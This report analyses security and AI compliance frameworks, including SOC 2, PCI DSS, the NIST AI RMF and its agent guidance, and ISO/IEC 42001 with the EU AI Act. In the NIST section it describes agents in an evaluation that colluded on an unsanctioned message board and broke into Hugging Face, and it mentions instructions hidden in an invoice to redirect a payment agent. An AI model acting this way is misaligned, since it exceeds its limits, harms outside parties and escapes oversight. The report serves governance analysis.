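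Corporate Compliance Insights describes Delve's accusers as former customers who worked from a leaked internal spreadsheet. They claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. Some repetition is normal when clients start from the same templates, but test results and exceptions should differ between companies, so this much similarity would be hard to explain innocently. Delve denied generating reports, according to Development Corporate, and the allegations were unproven when IANS wrote about them.

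If the allegations are true, customers relied on reports based on little or no testing, and IANS warns that those customers may be liable. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises readers of SOC 2 reports to evaluate the scope, the rigour of the tests and the findings for themselves. Specific results, such as the missing handbook signatures at ANS, suggest that an auditor did the tests. A buyer who only asks whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report will not notice if such details are missing.

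### Whether certification reduces breaches

Critics of compliance often cite the American retailer Target. Auditors certified it as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and two months later a breach exposed 40 million payment cards. The case shows that a compliant company can be breached, but not that compliance is useless. Every large merchant has to comply, so most large thefts of card data will involve a recently certified merchant even if compliance reduces the number of thefts.

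A fair test would compare breach rates at certified companies and similar uncertified ones. This is difficult because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, and because companies rarely disclose much about their breaches. Neither Stevens and colleagues nor Rahaman and colleagues attempted it. Their studies measure the flaws that remain after compliance and do not directly measure how many breaches compliance prevents.

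There is some evidence that assessments improve security. The test shop had fewer flaws after every scan, even with the weakest service, and after the strictest one, about three-quarters of the flaws it could have detected were gone. A PCI assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies typically assign one or two people full-time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection to finish overdue repairs. Inspections evidently prompt companies to make these repairs, but customers would be safer if companies made them sooner.

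### What a faster revision would have prevented

The theft of card details in the shopper's browser is probably the best example of a failure that newer text could have reduced. In September 2018, British Airways and the electronics retailer Newegg both disclosed such attacks, in which malicious code on a payment page copies the card number as the customer types it. Rapid7's *The Newegg Breach* (2018) argued that both companies had followed PCI DSS, which focused on protecting card data once it reached the company's server. Rapid7 sells security products, so it had an interest in finding the standard inadequate.

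Rahaman and colleagues thought PCI DSS already covered part of the problem. They counted a failure to check outside code as a violation of its existing rules on secure programming, but only one of the six scanning services in their study reported it. An explicit requirement would have settled whether this was a violation. Version 4.0 added requirements for scripts on payment pages, but they became mandatory only on 31 March 2025, six and a half years after the two attacks.

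Faster revision would also have helped with Publication 1075. Twelve of its 81 flaws concerned portable devices or cloud storage. The chapter with the most flaws (40) came from older versions of NIST's control catalogue, which NIST had since updated twice. The chapter still required regular password changes, so complying with it could make an agency less secure.

When the problem is loose wording, how quickly a standard is revised matters less than what the new text says. A new edition that again says "significant change" leaves the same loophole, while a precise one may soon be out of date, as the rule on CGI scripts was. No revision would have made scanning services enforce rules they already had, or stopped anyone from inventing evidence. Those failures call for better supervision of assessors. The lender's excessive permissions are partly a problem with the text and partly one of supervision,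 since with a specific control the auditor would know what to look for but would still have to check.

Framework owners also need to hear about flaws before they can fix them. When Stevens and colleagues tried to report the flaws they had found, none of the three standards was open for comments or had another channel for reports. They contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automatic replies. The PCI council was more receptive, because one of its member organisations passed the findings to the group drafting version 4.0. The group told the researchers that it had adopted one of their recommendations and was considering others, but the new version did not come out until March 2022, three and a half years after the study ended.

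## How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework has followed the technology

NIST, the American standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI in any sector, and NIST does not certify organisations that follow it. NIST has not changed the core text since then, but has published separate documents, first on generative AI and then on AI agents. Agents are AI systems that use tools and software to pursue a goal with limited human supervision. NIST can issue guidance quickly this way, but organisations have to find the documents and combine them.

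### The core text

Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists the steps that followed: a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, and two drafts in 2022. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. ISO allows twice that time to develop a standard.

The core text describes outcomes an organisation should achieve. NIST groups them into four functions and divides the functions into 72 subcategories, which are the framework's equivalent of controls.

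| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibilities and trains staff | 19 |
| Map | Works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and responds to incidents | 13 |

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may choose which subcategories to apply. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) does not set an acceptable level of risk. Where no law or industry guideline sets one, it leaves each organisation to define a reasonable level for itself. Strictly speaking, the framework is a control catalogue rather than a compliance framework, because it has no rules for assessing organisations.

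The framework does call for some independent checking. Under subcategory MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments should involve outside assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, so a colleague from another team would be enough. When a supplier says it follows the framework, the customer learns much less than it would from an ISO certificate, because the supplier may have picked ten subcategories and checked them itself.

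The customer can also ask for two profiles that the framework describes. The "current profile" records how an organisation manages AI risk now, and the "target profile" records what it wants to achieve. A supplier that shares both, with evidence for the first, has at least made specific claims that someone else could check.

### One subcategory and the evidence for it

MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". It also calls for the people responsible to know that this is their job.

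Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. It could show a reviewer a page naming the people who may withdraw the model, the error rate at which they must do so, and the setting that sends applications to human staff instead. The reviewer would also need a record of the last time the bank tried this setting, and could check everything in an afternoon.

Now suppose the same bank gives an AI agent access to its payment system to pay suppliers' invoices. A similar page and switch would appear to satisfy MANAGE 2.4, but switching off the model may not stop the harm. Payments may already be on their way, the agent may have started other agents, and its login credentials may still work. It could make thousands of payments before anyone notices a problem. Good evidence would include a limit above which the payment system blocks the agent automatically, a way to cancel all its credentials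 at once, and a drill showing how many seconds this takes. The subcategory doesn't require any of these or set a time limit, so the bank could meet it with either set of evidence.

GOVERN 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, but it doesn't specify whether the bank must list a short-lived helper that the payment agent starts. The same question arose in cloud computing about short-lived virtual servers.

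The framework's wording is general enough to still apply to agents, which few companies used when NIST wrote it. None of the 72 subcategories mentions agents. The core text has mentioned generative models since the first edition, but only in MAP 2.1, as an example of the methods an organisation should identify.

NIST also wrote subcategories for unforeseen risks. MANAGE 2.3 calls for procedures to deal with a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it, and MEASURE 3.2 covers risks that are hard to measure with existing techniques. These subcategories, like ISO/IEC 27001's duty to assess risks, help inexperienced organisations least.

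### The Generative AI Profile

NIST intended from the start to cover particular technologies in profiles, and the 2023 framework mentions large language models (the models behind chatbots) as a possible subject. President Biden ordered a profile on generative AI in 2023, and NIST released it on 26 July 2024, 18 months after the framework. The profile is companion guidance to the framework and is also voluntary.

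NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The table below groups them as the framework suggests.

| Where the risk comes from | Risks |
|---|---|
| The model or system | Confident false statements; violent, dangerous or hateful content; bias and excessive uniformity; components from third parties that nobody can trace |
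| People's use of it | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; hacking; disinformation; abusive imagery; over-reliance on the system or emotional attachment to it |
| Wider effects on society | Environmental damage; infringement of intellectual property |
| All three | Loss of privacy |

Suggested actions for managing these risks fill about 35 pages. They are much more specific to generative AI than the core is, but they don't cover all 12 risks evenly. The public working group that advised NIST considered only four topics, and the suggested actions mainly address those: governance, tracing where content came from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents.

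NIST also restricted the profile to risks for which evidence already existed, and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. Waiting for evidence is a common and reasonable way to keep guesswork out of a document that thousands of companies may follow, but in a field that moves this quickly, it also means the profile starts to go out of date almost immediately. NIST included automated hacking, for instance, but grouped it with misuse by people. That description does not fit an agent that attacks another company's computers without anyone telling it to, as happened two years later.

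The profile's section on weapons cites research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offered. NIST limited this conclusion to the models of the time, and later models may well give different results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published for comment on 24 November, covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. NIST promised in 2024 to add further risks and actions to the profile in future revisions, but its framework page still lists the July 2024 edition.

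### A profile still to come

The next profile, for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, is still only planned. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced that NIST was starting work on it in a two-page concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. Their examples of systems it might cover include agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, plant monitoring systems, and autonomous robots and vehicles.

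The note is most useful for its questions to operators. NIST asks which existing policies they would have to reinterpret before applying them to AI, and where they find the guidance confusing or contradictory. Framework owners rarely ask this so early. But seminars, working sessions and drafts come next, and in the meantime the note is of little use to an operator that already uses an agent in a control room.

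### The revision of version 1.0

NIST is also revising the core text, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which gives no date. When NIST published version 1.0, it expected to hold a formal review by 2028 and planned to number a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0.

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) page now notes. The diversity instruction would affect the core most. All of GOVERN 3 comes under a heading on workforce diversity, and MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, doesn't mention the climate but might be removed too. The misinformation instruction would have more effect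 on the Generative AI Profile, where misinformation is part of one of the 12 risks.

None of these deletions would help anyone who runs an AI agent. NIST may well use the revision to add material on agents too, but readers will have to compare the subcategories to see whether the text has caught up with the technology, because a new version number alone will not show that.

NIST's timetable also depends heavily on political orders. Congress ordered the framework, one president ordered the Generative AI Profile, and the next ordered the deletions. Such orders can speed NIST up, but they also make the text less stable, since a subcategory that a company has built its policies around could be removed after an election.

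### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Since autumn 2026, American agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The White House set the example with its Super Intelligence Force. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that this task force will implement an accord with six leading AI developers. NIST's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*.

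Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but the agencies use it more broadly. The OCC, the banking regulator that penalised Capital One, now gives its examiners a framework for banks' use of "Super Intelligence" in everyday tasks such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service (OCC, 2026). In these documents the term can therefore be read as "AI". The AI Risk Management Framework has kept its old name, so someone who searches NIST's publications for only one of the two terms will miss some of them.

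### What NIST has published on agents

NIST issued a request for information on AI agents early in 2026 and began an initiative on standards for them. Several documents of very different standing came out in the autumn.

| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Joint practices for incidents in training and evaluation | Voluntary guidance, version 1.0 |
| 27 October 2026 | Post on managing agents' identities | Blog post |
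| 2 November 2026 | IR 8621, on managing AI incidents | Final report of a workshop |
| 9 November 2026 | SP 2400-102 E2026, on attacks and defences | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |

None of them is core text, and only the joint practices are finished guidance.

When an agent logs in to a system, the owner needs to know which agent it is, whom it is acting for and what it may do. The lender whose filtering program could read every loan application had the same problem with an ordinary program. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second blog post in a NIST series, addresses this problem. A blog post can be helpful and quick to publish, but an assessor has no reason to treat it as a requirement.

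The November draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is a taxonomy that classifies attacks on AI systems and gives each an agreed name. It builds on an earlier NIST series and sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. NIST (2026) describes the new edition as focused on agents, with a separate index of attacks on them. NIST intends the taxonomy as a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides. It doesn't tell companies what to do, so guidance based on the final version is at least one more step away.

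### The break-in and the October practices

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

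About three months later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released ten voluntary practices for such incidents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) described them in the trade press on 19 October.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that either break the limits its operator set or weaken human oversight. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and there may be no hacking. It could be a control incident if the bank's agent paid an invoice from a supplier it had been told not to pay.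 If the agent paid because a fraudster had hidden instructions in the invoice, the agencies would count the payment as instructed and treat the fraud as the primary cause.

The recommendations under the first practice, on technical controls, are much more specific than MANAGE 2.4. Developers should:

- give agents access only to what they need for the task;
- limit communication between agents to intended channels;
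- restrict network access, where possible to a list of approved destinations;
- build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly;
- expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in security frequently.

The second and third would have been directly relevant in July, when agents coordinated on a message board and reached another company's systems. The last is the biggest change from older security advice, because the company has to assume when designing its defences that its own software will probe them. Older advice treats that software as something to protect from attackers.

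The timing and content of the agencies' practices suggest that the break-in influenced them, but the agencies did not produce them from scratch in the three months that followed. NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants, on 14 May, two months before the break-in. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) traces the work to a federal directive and links to the Action Plan. The workshop's report, IR 8621, came out on 2 November, after the practices.

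The agencies could also base most of their technical advice on existing cybersecurity guidance, interpreted for the new technology. Eight of the ten recommendations on technical controls refer to outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the general list that Neto and colleagues compared with the attack on Capital One. Restricting an agent's access, for example, applies the old rule of giving every account only the access it needs. One of the two exceptions is the recommendation to give agents clear instructions about the scope of their task and any rules they must follow.

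Some of the guidance is unfinished. The agencies tell developers to establish a scoring system for the severity of control incidents, but list severity scores among the areas for future work. Without a common scale, two developers could give the same event very different scores. More modestly, NIST may also update SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and clarify which duties belong to a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the people who use it, according to the workshop bulletin.

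That division of duties caused much of the confusion about cloud computing, and the October practices don't settle how to divide duties for agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents. The bank did not train its agent. It can limit the agent's access to the payment system, but its contract will determine whether it can inspect the model or see the developer's incident reports.

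### A general core with dated additions

To write controls for its payment agent, the bank would start by choosing the relevant subcategories from the framework's 72. If the agent runs on a language model, as most do, the bank would also need the Generative AI Profile. It would take technical measures from the October practices and decide for itself which ones suit a company that only uses an agent. Its guidance on attacks would come from a draft that may change after 18 December, and its guidance on logins from a series of blog posts. The bank would probably also look at NIST's security documents, since NIST is separately writing AI overlays for its security controls and a Cyber AI Profile for its Cybersecurity Framework.

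The documents don't always cross-reference each other. The recommendation on terminating an agent's activity refers to an outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework but not to MANAGE 2.4, so the bank has to notice that the two are related. A large bank can pay someone to do this, but a small company may read only the core text, which is the document least likely to cover its problem.

Putting everything in the core would probably have been worse. In January 2023 nobody could have written good controls for agents. Even now, adding the October practices to the core would lock in advice that new technical solutions are expected to reshape. Separate documents let NIST replace the parts that become outdated fastest. This also fits NIST's wider view of AI security, since it has published a mathematical proof supporting continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026).

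The 2023 framework asks organisations to test their systems, but NIST admitted in the same text that experts did not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk. Because this duty was general, NIST could publish it anyway and work on the tests later. In July 2026 it announced an evaluation programme. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas.

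A better index would remove much of the inconvenience. NIST already publishes an online Playbook that suggests actions for achieving the framework's outcomes, and in 2023 it planned to review comments on the Playbook twice a year. If each Playbook entry listed the current guidance on agents, with its date and status, the bank could look up MANAGE 2.4 and quickly find the October practices.

A company's statement that it follows the framework can mean different things. In December 2026, one company could mean the 2023 core alone, while another could mean the core, the Generative AI Profile and the October practices. Both statements would be true, and no assessor has to check either. A customer should therefore ask for a list of the documents the company used, with their versions and dates, and the evidence for each subcategory it chose. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a dated Statement of Applicability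 provides much of this information, but a certification body has also examined the company.

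## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of AI management

An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, whereas the NIST framework has no such certification. The standard is for management systems, so a certificate covers how an organisation makes and reviews decisions about AI, not how its AI systems perform. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out, but it doesn't mention generative AI or agents. Companies that sell agents are still obtaining certificates, much as Dropbox did under an edition of ISO/IEC 27001 that had no control specific to cloud services.

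### What the standard requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. Its main clauses follow the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. A company sets an AI policy, assesses its risks, chooses controls, audits itself and reports the results to top management. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can run the two systems together. Under the shared structure, every certified company must also decide whether climate change is relevant to it, but no clause requires it to state whether it uses a chatbot.

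The main addition is the AI system impact assessment. The company must assess how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies through intended use or foreseeable misuse. It must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment.

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine areas.

| Area | Controls | What one of them requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
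| Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data an AI system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals |
| System life cycle | 9 | Plan each deployment |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for users and others | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use | 3 | Keep to the system's intended use |
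| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities among everyone involved |

As under ISO/IEC 27001, the company compares its own controls with this list and writes a Statement of Applicability that justifies any it leaves out. Annex B of the same document gives advice on each control. The company must consider this advice but doesn't have to follow it or explain why it didn't.

ISO/IEC 42001 has included a control on dividing responsibilities, shown in the last row of the table, since its first edition. This is an improvement on the early years of cloud computing, when customers and providers often misunderstood who was responsible for what.

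### One control in an audit

Control A.6.2.8 requires a company to decide when its AI systems should record event logs, which must at least be whenever a system is in use. Suppose an auditor visits the bank whose AI agent pays suppliers' invoices. The auditor would probably first check the Statement of Applicability to confirm that the bank has adopted the control, then ask for the document recording what the bank decided to log and when.

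The auditor might then pick five working days from the past year and compare the agent's logs for those days with the payment system's records. If the agent made payments on all five days but has logs for only three, the bank has a nonconformity, ISO's term for a failure to meet a requirement. The bank must correct the problem, consider the cause and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. The auditor could also ask how long the bank keeps the logs and who reads them.

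The control doesn't specify what a log must contain. Annex B suggests recording the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside its intended range. This suits a model that scores one loan application at a time. To investigate a wrong payment by an agent, the bank would also need to know which tools the agent used, whose credentials it had, which other agents it started and what text it had read beforehand. A log that recorded much less could arguably satisfy the control. A good auditor might still object, but would have to base the objection on the bank's own risk assessment.

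SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, has a separate project on logging, ISO/IEC 24970. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), it will provide requirements and guidance on structuring information about events in AI systems. The standard could fill the gap, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not cite it, so a company can be certified without using it.

### No threshold for behaviour

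A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification chooses what to measure and what result is good enough, because the standard sets no threshold for how a model behaves. The standard's own example of a measure is the F1 score, which equals 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Here *P* is precision, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and *R* is recall, the share of real cases that it finds.

Suppose a fraud model flags 100 payments, of which 60 are fraudulent, and misses another 60 fraudulent ones. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.55. One bank requires an F1 score of at least 0.5 and deploys the model. Another requires 0.9, so it cannot deploy the same model without breaking its own rule. Both banks can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The second bank could also lower its requirement to 0.5, document its reasons and deploy the model. An auditor can question a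 low requirement, but the standard sets no minimum score that the bank must meet.

The same is true of more dangerous behaviour. The standard sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give harmful instructions and includes no test of whether an agent stops when someone tells it to. ISO's catalogue page for the standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), describes it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

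A single threshold would make little sense for a standard that covers fraud detection, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. But a buyer who sees "certified" next to an AI product's name could easily assume that someone has tested the product against such a threshold.

### Drafting before and after ChatGPT

SC 42 began work on an AI management standard three years before ChatGPT's release. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that the committee set up an advisory group on the standard in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project plan in October 2020. The standard was still in development when SC 42 met online from 24 October to 2 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

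The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is dated 22 September 2023. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December, nearly four months after the due date listed in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023). The project took a little over three years from the approval of its plan.

The final draft therefore came almost ten months after ChatGPT's release, but the published text doesn't contain the terms "generative AI", "language model", "prompt" or "AI agent". It comes closest in Annex B, which mentions deepfakes as a form of misinformation and suggests telling users when AI has created an image. Annex B also lists three security threats specific to AI: data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). It doesn't list the attack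 that matters most to the bank's agent, in which a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice. The list is explicitly incomplete, so a company should consider other threats, but it can only consider those it knows about.

The drafters may have preferred general wording that would last, or they may have been reluctant to reopen a text that national bodies had already discussed for years. In mid-2026, ISO still listed the first edition as current and showed no revision.

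### Adding the new terms elsewhere

SC 42 is instead defining generative AI in its amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard on which ISO/IEC 42001 relies. The project began on 24 May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, according to *Information technology*, the project record from the German standards body DIN. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025), adds definitions of "AI model", generative AI and other terms. In mid-2026, a few months before SC 42's planned publication date, iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025* (2025) still listed the Slovenian edition as "Not Published".

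Even after publication, the new definitions may not apply to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard cites the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, and under its rule for dated references, "only the edition cited applies". Amendments are included only for undated references, but the clause on definitions refers to ISO/IEC 22989 without a date. If the dated reference governs, SC 42 would have to amend ISO/IEC 42001 too before its users had an official definition of generative AI. This probably matters little in practice, because a definition would add no duty and would leave the 38 controls unchanged.

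Other standards are also changing. A second amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, which describes systems that use machine learning, entered the work programme on 27 October 2025, according to ISO's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)*. SC 42 also asked its experts to begin reviewing the terminology standard 18 months before the formal review due in 2027.

Agreement on new projects is harder to reach. In October 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, SC 42 decided to hold a ballot on whether to start writing guidance about the quality of data that generative AI produces. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, and four other countries abstained.

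### Auditors and certificates

A company seeking certification goes through a two-stage audit. Sensiba's *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?* describes the first stage, in which the auditor reviews the company's policies and procedures, judges whether it understands the requirements and reports any gaps. In the second stage, the auditor checks whether the company follows those policies and procedures. According to SQS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the certificate then follows ISO's usual three-year cycle, with a surveillance audit every year.

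Certification began before there were specific rules for the auditors. In November 2024 AWS announced an accredited certificate, which it described as the first for a major cloud provider. On 9 December the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited BSI, the British standards body, to issue certificates (BSI, 2024). ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, came out only on 7 July 2025, more than four months late (iTeh Standards, 2025). SC 42 saw the need for these rules early, since it had agreed to put the project to a ballot in autumn 2022.

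Until July 2025, certification bodies worked under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of any management system. BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) cites the newness of this certification market as a reason for specific competence criteria. An auditor who has spent ten years checking password policies may know how to audit a management system but not how to question a test of a language model. Readers of earlier certificates have less information about what the auditors had to know, but those certificates aren't necessarily worse, since accreditation bodies had already reviewed some of the certifiers.

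Nobody seems to publish a reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 but no figure for ISO/IEC 42001. The only worldwide estimate comes from an October 2026 press release by Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026). Aventra said it was among "fewer than 400 organizations worldwide" with a certificate. The company gives no source and has an interest in making its certificate sound rare. If the number is roughly right, ISO/IEC 27001 has more than 200 times as many certificates.

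More organisations are interested in the standard than are certified to it. In research published by BSI, which sells audits, 26% of organisations reported taking steps to "align" with the standard. Aligning can mean as little as reading the standard and changing a policy.

The certificates that companies have announced differ a lot in scope.

| Holder | Announced | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
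| Amazon Web Services | November 2024 | Four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | The company's AI management system |
| Loyalty Juggernaut, a maker of loyalty-programme software | September 2026 | The management system for its "Agentic Systems portfolio" |
| Aventra Group | October 2026 | Operations, technology infrastructure and main business applications |

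AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* gives the date of Anthropic's certificate used here, and lists IBM's Granite models, the software company UiPath and Changi Airport as later holders. Amazon's certificate is two months older than Anthropic's, although the handbook calls Anthropic's the first of its kind.

Amazon's certificate covers how the company manages Bedrock, a service through which customers use models from several developers. A customer who wants to know how another company trained one of those models therefore has to ask that company. Amazon passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

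Loyalty Juggernaut's certificate, reported in Thailand Business News' *Loyalty Juggernaut Advances Responsible AI with ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), is the closest parallel to Dropbox's. BSI certified the company's management of a set of agents under a standard that doesn't mention agents. The company may manage them very well. The certificate shows that it has a process for doing so, but gives little information about what the agents may do or how anyone stops them.

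Some certificate holders promise their customers much more. Aventra claims that its certificate lets clients "entirely bypass" supplier reviews that would otherwise take months. A client that skipped its review on this basis would be relying on Aventra's own decisions about which risks were acceptable, without having seen them.

### Europe, where the law waited for the standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives standards a legal role. It places duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that score loan applications or screen job candidates. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request, is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. The presumption applies only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

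The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including publishing some drafts without a separate final vote if they passed the enquiry vote.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same subjects. But the Act requires a system that ensures each product complies with the law, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to manage AI according to its own policy and objectives. Under the standard, a company decides how much risk to accept and can exclude controls it judges unnecessary after a risk assessment, but it cannot exclude legal duties in this way.

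Event logs show the difference. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank decides how long to keep the logs of its loan-scoring model. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A bank that provides its own model and deletes the logs after 30 days could have a well-documented policy but still break the law. (An auditor should catch this if the bank has identified the Act as a requirement that applies to it, since the standard tells companies to consider their legal obligations.)

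JTC 21 therefore drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, on quality management systems for the purposes of the Act. It went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025, six months after the original deadline.

CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. JTC 21's draft entered its enquiry on 20 November 2025, and CEN approved it on 13 March 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, which covers the Slovenian edition and reproduces the notice of approval. The process took less than four months because CEN approved the text "without any modification", in the words of the notice. National standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. The text does not contain the word "generative", although CEN approved it more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

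Adoption as a European standard did not make ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard, and the European foreword does not mention the AI Act. A supplier can truthfully advertise a certificate to a "European standard" on AI, and a customer could easily take this to mean that the supplier's products comply with the Act.

The missing standards also delayed parts of the law. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because companies did not yet have the standards they needed to comply. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on new dates in May 2026. Duties for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules will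 apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

When older security frameworks fell behind, companies were still assessed under the old text. Europe instead postponed the legal duties. The delay spares companies from guessing what the law requires, but people applying for loans or jobs must wait longer for its protection.

### Reassessment as a substitute for revision

ISO presents the standard as useful "even as the technology is rapidly evolving". The argument is that a management system doesn't need a new control for each technology, because the company must reassess its risks when something changes. A company that starts using agents, for example, must work out what could go wrong and add its own controls.

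The text supports this argument because it prompts companies to reassess when circumstances change, which a fixed list of safeguards would not do. As under ISO/IEC 27001, companies must reassess risks at planned intervals and when "significant changes are proposed or occur". Annex B suggests that a significant change in a system's level of automation can be a reason for a new impact assessment. Suppose the bank first used a model that drafted payments for staff to approve, and then replaced it with the agent that makes them. The level of automation has clearly changed, so the bank should reassess, even though the committee had not written about agents. Top management must also consider changes inside and outside the company when it reviews the management system.

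However, the standard doesn't define "significant", the same weakness that Stevens and colleagues found in the American rules on tax data. It also requires a new risk assessment when a significant change is proposed or occurs, but a new impact assessment only when one is "proposed to occur". If the agent's supplier replaces the underlying model without notice, the bank hasn't proposed a change. Read literally, the standard then requires the bank to reassess the risks but lets it wait until the next planned date to reconsider the effects on people. The drafters probably didn't intend this difference, and a sensible auditor would not accept it as an excuse.

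An auditor can verify a lot about a reassessment. The bank must have a record of it, and the auditor can check whether that record is dated before the agent's first payment. Designated managers must have approved the plan for dealing with the risks and accepted the risks that remain. The method must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", so the auditor can compare the last two assessments and ask about any risk rated "high" in one and "low" in the other. If the bank decided to block payments above €10,000, the auditor can watch someone attempt a payment of €10,001 in a test system.

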